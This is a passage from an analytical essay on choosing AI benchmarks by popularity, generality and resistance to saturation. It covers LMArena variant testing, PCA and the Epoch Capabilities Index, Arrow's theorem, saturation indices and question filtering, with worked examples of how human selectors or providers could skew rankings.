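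LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two simulation results that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and one of about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that such numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores spread, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the method in the table, a gain of 11 points from 50 equal variants implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would need a spread of about 65, far more than voting noise could produce.

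The operators' estimate looks much closer to the truth if the variants are equally good, but real variants differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' objections, distinguishes picking a lucky variant from picking a better one, and argues that helping to find the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

That defence depends on whether "better" means more capable or only better suited to Arena voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the Arena. If it does, at least part of such a gain would be gaming, because the score would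 improve much more than the underlying capability.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It promised that if more than ten models had been in testing at once, it would label scores "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted it to go further by publishing every score and setting a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main point, because the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well each company was doing.

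New votes can at least correct a lucky rating on the Arena, but if a provider runs a fixed benchmark ten times and reports the best result, the score stays too high until somebody else repeats the test.

### Stars and downloads

GitHub stars are easier to manipulate than release reports. Anyone with a free account can give one with a click, without running the benchmark or even opening it, and sellers offer stars in bulk. He, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's records for suspicious patterns, such as groups of accounts that starred the same projects together, and reported about 4.5 million suspected fake stars. Most of them promoted short-lived malware, and for other projects the publicity lasted less than two months. The study shows that a required minimum number of stars would be cheap to meet, although it covers software in general and doesn't show that anyone has bought stars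 for an AI benchmark.

Download counts can mislead even when no one manipulates them. A team whose automated system downloads a benchmark every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a large provider that stores one copy and runs it on every new model may add only one. The count also includes people who download the questions to train on them. A benchmark's maker could deliberately inflate the count with a short script that downloads the files repeatedly.

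Hosting sites can remove fake accounts and filter out repeated requests, but an authority would have to trust their methods. A release report is harder to fake because a named company has to publish it.

### Why providers' choices still carry information

Providers run and pay for many tests during development, so they learn which ones distinguish a new version of a model from the last, and few outsiders have that experience. When several rivals report the same benchmark, it is less likely that each chose it to make its own model look good, since they can't all come first. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* examined four releases, all of which reported results on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, two recent tests of coding and computer use.

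Shared tests also make comparison possible. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* could put the gap between the best Indian model and the leader at about 15 points on GPQA-diamond because leading, mid-sized and Indian models all had scores on that test. Wide use also saves money. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose MMLU-Pro as the first step of their assessment partly because most providers run it anyway.

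Choosing which period to count is difficult. A total going back several years would favour MMLU, which leading developers have stopped reporting. A count of only the latest releases would drop it, but would also let providers remove a test they dislike by simply leaving it out of their next report, whereas they can't erase citations. Under a rule that requires two companies out of five, a test that only two of them use would no longer qualify as soon as one stopped reporting it. A provider that wanted to avoid legal duties would have most reason to drop the tests on which its model does best, even though it would normally want to advertise those results.

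## Generality: broad ability and coverage of skills

A benchmark can be popular with researchers and companies and still test only one narrow skill. Under generality, the second criterion that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, a benchmark should test general capabilities or a skill that the other benchmarks in the basket don't cover.

A benchmark that measures broad ability well usually adds little to the coverage of skills, and vice versa. The normal evidence that a test measures general ability is that its scores rise and fall with scores on many other tests. But if those tests already predict its scores, running it adds little information. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten well-known benchmarks. The paper takes this as strong evidence of a general capability,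 but also as a limitation, because many of the benchmarks measure the same thing.

The word "or" makes the criterion very easy to meet. A selector can justify including a test by saying it is general if its results agree with those of the rest of the basket, or that it widens coverage if they don't. Because neither reason is quantified, the selector could defend almost any favoured test.

### Principal component analysis on five models

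Principal component analysis (PCA), the method Hobbhahn and colleagues use to combine scores, can quantify both meanings of generality. PCA replaces several columns of scores with a few combined scores, called components. The first component captures as much of the difference between models as any single combination can. The table below shows invented scores for five models on three tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | First component |
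|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | 75 | 75 | 75 | 1.04 |
| Knowledge specialist | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0.69 |
| Maths specialist | 60 | 90 | 60 | 0.69 |
| Coding specialist | 60 | 60 | 90 | 0.69 |
| Weak model | 15 | 15 | 15 | −3.11 |

The last column takes four steps.

1. Standardise each test by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. All three tests have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25.1, so a score of 75 becomes 0.60 and a score of 90 becomes 1.20. Without this step, the test with the widest spread of scores would dominate.
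2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. In this table it is 0.714 for every pair.
3. Find the weights that spread the models out most when multiplied by the standardised scores and added up. The squares of the weights must sum to 1. In matrix form, the weights w solve Rw = λw, where R is the table of correlations and λ, which should be as large as possible, is the variance of the combined score. The three tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 0.577, and λ is 1 + 0.714 + 0.714 = 2.43.
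4. Divide λ by the number of tests. Three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component explains 2.43/3, or 81%. The two remaining components explain about 9.5% each.

Each test has a correlation of 0.90 with the first component, which is a reasonable measure of generality in the first sense. A fourth test whose scores had no correlation with the other three would add a wholly new skill, so it would be ideal in the second sense. But PCA would give it a weight of zero in the first component, whose share of the variance would fall to 61%. An authority that admits a test for its coverage and then ranks models by the first component therefore defeats its own purpose, because a test counts for less the newer its skill is.

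### How much one factor explains

The JRC method comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). They collected scores for 77 base models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

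Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the method to 33 models and four tests, and their first three components explained 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. Their 93% total is much weaker evidence than the 97%, because the first three of four components explain at least 75% even if the tests are unrelated. With eight unrelated tests, three components would explain only 37.5%.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) repeated the exercise on other data. Zhu used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately.

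| Study | Models | Tests | Share of first component | Share if the tests were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | 12.5% |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | 33 | 4 | 69% | 25% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 8% |

All four found one dominant component, but the share it explains depends heavily on which models are in the table, as Ruan and colleagues warn. If the weak model is deleted from the invented table, the correlation between each pair of tests drops from 0.71 to −0.45, because among the four remaining models, those better at one thing tend to be worse at the others. The general factor, which came entirely from the weak model, disappears, and the two largest components explain 48% each. Someone could therefore make a basket of tests appear to measure general ability by adding a few old, weak models to the table.

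Something similar may have happened in real data. Krakauer split models by release date and ran PCA on their scores on four tests within each period. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that models have begun to specialise. But it's hard to rule out chance with four models, and Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

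Differences in release date also make unrelated skills look connected, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date explained half the variation in the leading factor, and removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%. Before running the analysis, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and reported the prediction as failed.

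A more basic problem with the JRC table is that it is, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge, a mock example with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. The table lists Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, at 73% on the hardest level of MATH, and GPT-4o at 48%. Entries like these can raise or lower the first component's share, because a model that fails on every test raises the correlations between tests, while one that fails on only some tests lowers them.

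The result also depends on the statistical method. Many studies use factor analysis, a relative of PCA that, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier factor analysis of 29 models on HELM, a large suite of language tasks, in which the biggest factor, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the shared variation. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with another factor, reasoning, so PCA would probably have put much of both into one large component. The number of factors to keep is partly a choice. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in its data but kept three, while Zhu's rule kept one.

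### Measuring what a test adds

Zhu's study also tried to measure generality in the second sense. Four of the 12 tests cover paid professional work or long tasks with tools, and buyers may assume that these tests measure something academic tests miss. Zhu checked this in two ways. First, Zhu removed the effect of release date and found that the four tests did not form a factor of their own.

The second was to hide one test at a time and predict its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted the four work-related tests better than one factor did, but the improvement was modest, and it reversed when Zhu switched from linear methods to ones based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the other eight tests better, so a single number leaves out information about both groups, not just the work-related tests.

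An authority could cite the second result to admit one of these tests for its coverage, or the first to exclude it. To prevent this, it would have to state its method before seeing the scores, as Zhu did for most of the analysis.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes a single general ability from the start. It doesn't use PCA, which needs a score, or an estimate, for every model on every test. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method, it had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula is:

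score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When C_m equals D_b, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope, α_b, controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. The formula is much like the one behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores, so two models can get comparable ratings even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

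Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and one with 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has a shallower slope, the same models should score 39% and 59%. The capability and difficulty numbers are arbitrary, because adding 10 to all of them would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

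The main assumption of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is that one number can describe a model's capability, which the paper admits is "of course not the case". The formula's prediction errors show where this assumption fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In a separate PCA of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

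The results held up in several robustness tests. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve. Dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times gave a median rate of progress of 0.54 units a year on the paper's original scale, against 0.55 with all of them, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. These tests support the long-run trend more than the order of the leading models, since the top ten were within about 0.2 units of one another.

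The researchers also tested for gaming by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that large developers had reported with capabilities estimated from benchmarks that none of them had. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference isn't statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate amount of gaming.

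### Tilting the common factor towards coding

None of these checks addresses the case where a selector adds more tests of one kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* itself acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the index, even though the questions and answers are the same.

Suppose the selector adds two more coding tests to the invented table, so similar to the first that every model gets the same score on all three. The correlations between subjects don't change, but coding now fills three of the five columns. The table below averages each model's scores using the weights from PCA's first component, rescaled to add up to 100%. This average ranks the models in the same order as the component itself, because all the tests have the same mean and spread.

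| | One coding test | Three coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight on coding | 33.3% | 63.7% |
| Weight on knowledge | 33.3% | 18.1% |
| Weight on maths | 33.3% | 18.1% |
| All-rounder's average | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Coding specialist's average | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Knowledge or maths specialist's average | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| Share explained by first component | 81% | 84% |

The coding specialist overtakes the all-rounder, although neither model has changed. A plain average of the five tests would put 60% of the weight on coding. PCA puts slightly more on it because it gives more weight to tests whose scores are correlated.

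The usual diagnostics also improve. The first component explains more of the variance, so the basket looks more like a measure of one general ability. Coding's correlation with that component rises from 0.90 to 0.97, while the correlation for knowledge and maths falls to 0.83. A selector who trusted these figures would conclude that coding was the most general skill in the basket, and could use that to justify adding a fourth coding test. Judging the basket by the second sense of generality reveals the problem, because the extra tests add no new skill.

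A provider can use the same trick to lower its score. A company with a strong coding model that wants to stay below a legal threshold could campaign for more knowledge tests. Adding two copies of the knowledge test instead would cut the coding specialist's average from 70 to 65.4.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how their ranking changes when benchmarks are removed from the basket, but not when similar ones are added. Removing any one of the four changed the order of 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models, judging by the rank correlations they report. Removing two changed up to 53 pairs. Their full basket of six has three programming tests, while the worked example has only one, HumanEval. The three are far from duplicates, but the example doesn't show how much weight programming would get with all six included.

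The ECI has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The list has many programming tests, including SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Aider Polyglot. It also has both versions of ARC-AGI and of OSWorld, a test of computer use. To avoid one case of double counting, Epoch AI uses only the new version of FrontierMath when a model has scores on both the old and new versions. Given Burnham's second component, each extra coding test probably helps Claude models a little, though there's no sign that Epoch AI chose the tests to favour anyone. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper, but that Epoch AI has full rights over the index. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for software engineering and maths, so readers can see gaps between the two that a model's overall position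 doesn't show.

A selector could prevent the tilt by first averaging all the coding test scores into one column. Someone would still have to decide which tests count as coding and whether, for example, repairing software and running machine-learning experiments are one skill or two.

### Diversity against stability

A selector might respond by making the set of tasks as varied as possible. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) showed that this makes a benchmark less stable. The paper treats a multi-task benchmark as an election in which tasks are voters and models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking and place models by how often they beat one another.

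Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, applies to the second type. With at least three models and three tasks, no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single task dictates the overall order.
- If every task puts model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models are present.
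- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Ranking by win rate breaks the third condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank three models. Four tasks give the order 1, 2, 3, another three give 2, 3, 1, and the last two give 3, 1, 2. Counting each comparison on each task, models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins and model 3 has 7. Then model 4 arrives and finishes immediately below model 2 on every task. Model 2 beats it nine times and model 1 beats it six times, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for model 1, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

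Model 4 behaves exactly like a slightly weaker version of model 2. A provider could therefore break a tie with a rival by releasing an inferior copy of its own model.

Arrow's theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and it doesn't cover averages, so Zhang and Hardt measured two quantities on 18 real benchmarks. Diversity runs from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are effectively random. Sensitivity is the most they could change the overall ranking by altering things that shouldn't matter. For benchmarks based on win rates, they added weaker models and checked whether the top fifth changed order. For benchmarks based on averages, they replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers. In theory, this keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores, so the task has less influence on the average.

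The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. For the seven based on averages, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on the measure of ranking change. For the 11 based on win rates, it was 0.61 or 0.50. SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models similarly, had a diversity of 0.13, and no model could move more than a third of the way up or down the ranking. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and one model could move 86% of the way, or about 85 places in a ranking of 100 models.

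These are worst cases, and some of the changes are hardly "irrelevant". Zhang and Hardt allowed themselves to randomise nearly all of a task's answers, which is close to deleting the task. When they had to keep at least half the answers, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move 45% of the way through the ranking. Standardising the scores first, as the JRC method does, should cancel the effect of randomising answers because it restores the gaps that the noise shrank, but it doesn't address near-duplicate tests.

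*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theorem's fourth condition is too strong, since real rankings aren't arbitrary. The paper studies how different measures, such as accuracy and speed, rank models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In some cases, the models can be placed on a line so that each measure has a best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. A majority vote among the measures on each pair of models then gives a consistent order, which adding another model doesn't change. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%.

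Most combinations therefore lack the guarantee. Gordienko and colleagues found that when models were ordered by average rank instead of majority vote, adding one model could reorder the others in 44 of the 57 subjects. In high-school world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already there, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude, which lowered Claude's rank on speed.

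Each test added to broaden coverage makes the overall ranking depend more on the selector's other choices, including how the tests are weighted and which models are compared. A set of similar tests gives a steadier ranking, but of a narrower ability.

### Whether any test can be general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues reject the idea of a general benchmark. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The rooms follow no system, with one just for carrots, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

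They first criticize how designers choose tasks. To measure general ability, they argue, designers would start from a theory of that ability, but they often use whatever tasks are available. The creators of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, found its tasks through an informal survey of colleagues. GLUE is meant to test general language understanding, but it covers only English and doesn't test pragmatics, which is how meaning depends on the situation and the speaker.

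Their second argument would apply even to a carefully designed test. Any dataset is finite and reflects someone's point of view, while the range of situations a model might face is open-ended. A larger dataset has the same limits. In their words, "A large closed problem is not an open problem". ImageNet had more than 14 million images, but its creators gathered them with English search terms, and Hindi terms would have produced a very different collection. On this view, no benchmark can meet the criterion in its first sense, and a selector who claims otherwise gives a narrow test more authority than it deserves.

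Defenders of a common factor can accept nearly all of this, because they need only a combined score, not a universal test. That score must stay much the same when the tests change and must predict results on tests that weren't used to compute it. Krakauer describes a similar distinction in research on human intelligence. Scores on different tests rise together, and this statistical regularity can be useful whether or not a single mental capacity causes it. In people, general factors derived from separate sets of tests have correlated with each other above 0.95.

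There is some evidence that AI benchmarks can predict results on other tests. Ruan and colleagues used simple tests and models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict accurately how GPT-4 would perform as an agent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined benchmark scores into a capability estimate that explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons (the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate). The typical single benchmark explained 62%. Both studies predicted test results from other tests, so they don't show whether benchmarks predict results in real use.

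The defence works only for comparing models on the kinds of skill that the basket covers, because PCA can only find patterns in the test scores it is given. For example, a first component that explains 90% of the variance in five English-language tests is no evidence of how well a model handles Hindi.

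## Resistance to saturation

A popular, broad and carefully made benchmark may still give five leading models almost the same score. Whether it counts as saturated depends heavily on the definition, and people who want to keep or drop the benchmark can influence the answer.

### The JRC rule and wrong answer keys

The JRC rule counts a benchmark as saturated only when the top three models score within one percentage point of the ceiling, which is very strict for a short test. HumanEval has 164 problems worth about 0.6 points each, so each of the three models could miss only one. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect that HumanEval is saturated, but the three best scores in their table are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so it doesn't meet the rule.

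The rule requires a score of 99%, so wrong answer keys can stop it from ever applying. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong keys. A model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and could score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the key. Such a model can reach 99% only if no more than 1% of the keys are wrong, and the estimated error rate for MMLU is more than six times that. A model that had memorised the answer key could still reach 99%, so the rule might apply because of contamination rather than ability.

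Exams written for people can also have errors in their answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school exam, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 93%.

An authority can solve the problem by lowering the ceiling, but a small change in the ceiling can then decide whether a test stays. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, Akhtar and colleagues list the three best scores as 99.2%, 99.0% and 98.3%. If the authority finds three wrong answer keys, the ceiling is 99.4% and the threshold, one point lower, is 98.4%. That is just above the third score, so the test stays. If it finds a fourth, the threshold falls to 98.2% and the authority drops the test. An authority that looks for errors only in tests it already wants to drop could decide the result without breaking any rule.

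Wrong answer keys also account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong as models improve. If 3% of the keys are wrong and a model gets 1% of the questions wrong, about three-quarters of the answers marked wrong are right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) had experts sort answers marked wrong into model errors, faults in the question or reference solution, and grader errors, where the software rejects a correct answer written in a different form. The re-graded scores showed that leading physics benchmarks were nearly saturated.

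The JRC rule has no lower limit either. A test on which every model scores 2% would pass, although it separates the best models no better than one on which they all score 99%.

### Reaching human level

Human performance is another common standard. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) notes that models passed it on SuperGLUE within eighteen months of the benchmark's release. The human score depends on which people take the test and which questions they get.

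*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents a test of 544 prompts that most people should find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions without a calculator or other tools, and answered correctly 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, and removed others for quality reasons. Removing these questions raised the human baseline by more than ten points, to 90.8% on the 136 that remained.

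Twelve of the 18 models tested scored above 90.8% on a single try, so by this standard the benchmark was saturated for most of them at release. Yet their scores ranged from 91.2% to 97.8%. An average can also hide large differences in what people and models find hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

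### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues ignore the ceiling and measure whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models is large compared with the uncertainty in their scores:

S = exp(−R²)

R = (p₁ − p₅) / SE

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₅(1 − p₅)) / n^α]

Here p₁ and p₅ are the two models' scores as fractions, n is the number of questions, and SE is the standard error of the gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is comparatively large. In the study, an S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

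The exponent α controls how much evidence each question provides. With α = 1, every question counts as a separate piece of evidence, as in an ordinary standard error. With α = 0, the whole test counts as one question. The study uses α = 0.5, which makes 100 questions count as 10.

This choice can change the result. The five best HumanEval scores in the JRC table are 0.970, 0.951, 0.939, 0.939 and 0.902, so the gap between the first and fifth is 6.8 percentage points.

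| α | The 164 problems count as | Standard error, in points | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 2.7 | 2.54 | 0.002 | very low |
| 0.5 | about 13 | 9.6 | 0.71 | 0.60 | moderate |
| 0 | 1 | 34.3 | 0.20 | 0.96 | very high |

Using α = 1 can make chance differences between models look meaningful. Suppose five models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The best and fifth-best will still be some distance apart, because they are the luckiest and unluckiest of the five. R would typically be about 1.6, which with α = 1 gives an index of about 0.07, so a test that can't separate the models at all would appear to separate them well. With α = 0.5 and 164 questions, the index would be about 0.81, which is much more sensible. This supports using a value below 1, but not 0.5 in particular.

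The index also depends on which models are eligible. Four of the five HumanEval scores come from OpenAI. If each company could enter only its best model, the five scores would range from 0.970 to 0.860, and the index would fall from 0.60 to 0.35. A provider that wanted a test dropped could raise the index by releasing several near-identical models that filled the top five places.

The next table applies the study's setting to five benchmarks. The HumanEval and GPQA-diamond values are calculated from listed scores, and the study reports the other three.

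| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 | very high |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | very high |
| GPQA-diamond | 4.8 | 0.80 | high |
| HumanEval (JRC data) | 6.8 | 0.60 | moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 | low |

With a ceiling of 100%, the JRC rule wouldn't count any of the five as saturated. The disagreement is sharpest for LiveBench, a regularly updated set of varied tasks. The leading models scored about 79%, leaving plenty of room for improvement, but their scores were so close that they did little to show which model was best. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation among the models.

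The GPQA-diamond value is based on the 564 questions the study lists, but the diamond subset has only 198. Using 198 would raise the index to 0.88.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 language-model benchmarks. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend alone was not statistically significant, but age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included many benchmark properties.

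Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index when a test has more problems. If HumanEval had ten times as many problems and the scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. A benchmark's maker could lower the index just as much by adding reworded copies of the original problems, which would add almost no information.

After controlling for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 (p = 0.12), and the correlation between appearances in company reports and saturation was only 0.05. So the study gives no good reason to think that choosing widely accepted benchmarks will, by itself, produce a set full of saturated ones, though choosing old benchmarks probably will.

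The researchers also found no meaningful difference between 56 public benchmarks and four private ones. They conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, but with only four private benchmarks, they could have missed even a fairly large benefit. Multiple-choice and other closed formats did no worse than open-ended ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

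These findings are all correlational. The study covered only benchmarks popular enough to have public leaderboards. Those leaderboards use different test conditions, may be out of date and often depend on scores that companies chose to report. If a strong model's developer doesn't publish its result, the top five models may look closer together or further apart than they really are.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

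The surest way to make a test look unsaturated is to remove the questions that current models answer correctly. The five best models on MATH-500 each missed between four and nine questions. If no two missed the same question and a selector keeps only the missed ones, about 35 remain. The models' scores on those questions range from about 74% to 89%, and the index falls from 0.92 to 0.66. The selector could call the result "MATH-500 Hard", although it contains no new questions.

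New benchmarks often use a similar filter openly. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited experts to submit questions and tried each one on several leading models. A question passed if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers helped reduce these to a public set of 2,500. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

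At launch, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the text questions. Phan and colleagues say the low scores were "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

A filter like this also lets through questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes. Suppose that each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question, that 3% had wrong keys, and that the models never matched those keys. All 2,100 faulty questions would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 that survived. Reviewers would then have to find them among questions chosen for being very hard to check.

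Later audits suggest that many faulty questions remained in Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and retested six models. On the corrected questions, their scores rose by between 30 and 40 percentage points, so the models had often been losing marks for right answers. The gains on the full set were smaller, because most questions hadn't changed. The faulty questions had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. After the corrections, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 45 to 36.

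Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote slightly altered versions of each question, which had to pass a similar filter, and grouped them into families. An audit removed 115 of the 251 families (46%) that had passed the human check, for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, unreliable grading or altered versions that changed the task. A later check flagged only 3% of the model answers marked wrong as possibly correct. A less careful team could have published all 251 families and reported lower scores.

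Loosening the filter and rechecking the hardest questions can reduce the damage. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), mathematicians' questions could qualify even if up to three of five models solved them. The mathematicians then reviewed all of their questions that no model had solved. Several had already found mistakes in their own questions while writing out the solutions.

### Why filtering biases comparisons

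Keeping only the questions that particular models fail lowers those models' scores more than the scores of equally capable rivals. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 candidate questions. They solve 700 of the same questions, each solves 100 that the other misses, and neither solves the last 100. If a test's makers keep only the 200 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B, which solved 100 of them, scores 50%.

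The same effect exaggerates progress after a benchmark's release. If B comes out a month after A, it will look like a huge advance. This probably explains some of the early improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, since newer models weren't used to choose the questions. Repeating the test can also raise A's score, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Phan and colleagues attribute the original models' scores above zero to this randomness.

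A company's later models may inherit the weaknesses of its earlier ones, so the bias could outlast the models used for filtering. Kelly and colleagues first filtered questions against two models each from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then added one more from each of Google and Anthropic when they wrote the altered versions. OpenAI's models took the top two places. Those models may simply be better, and 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the questions were finished. But the questions were filtered against more models from Google and Anthropic, so they may exploit those companies' weaknesses more than OpenAI's. The published scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

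Anyone who controls the filter could exploit this deliberately. A provider could help build a "hard" benchmark from questions that its rival's model fails, and every published score would still be accurate. Filtering against a panel of models from different companies reduces the problem, particularly if each company contributes the same number of models of similar capability. Reporting results separately for the models on the panel would also help.

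### Scoring more harshly

A selector can also leave more room for scores to improve by keeping the same questions and setting a stricter standard for success. In Humanity's First Exam, each family contains four versions of a question. Kelly and colleagues ran every version six times, then estimated how often four random attempts at each version would all be correct. A model therefore succeeds on a family only if all 16 answers are right.

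| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points on single tries to 29.4 on the stricter score. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index for the top five models is about 0.89 for single tries and about 0.48 for the stricter score. The second figure is rough because their formula for uncertainty assumes ordinary accuracy scores. Still, the same answers can make the benchmark look highly or only moderately saturated, depending on how they are scored.

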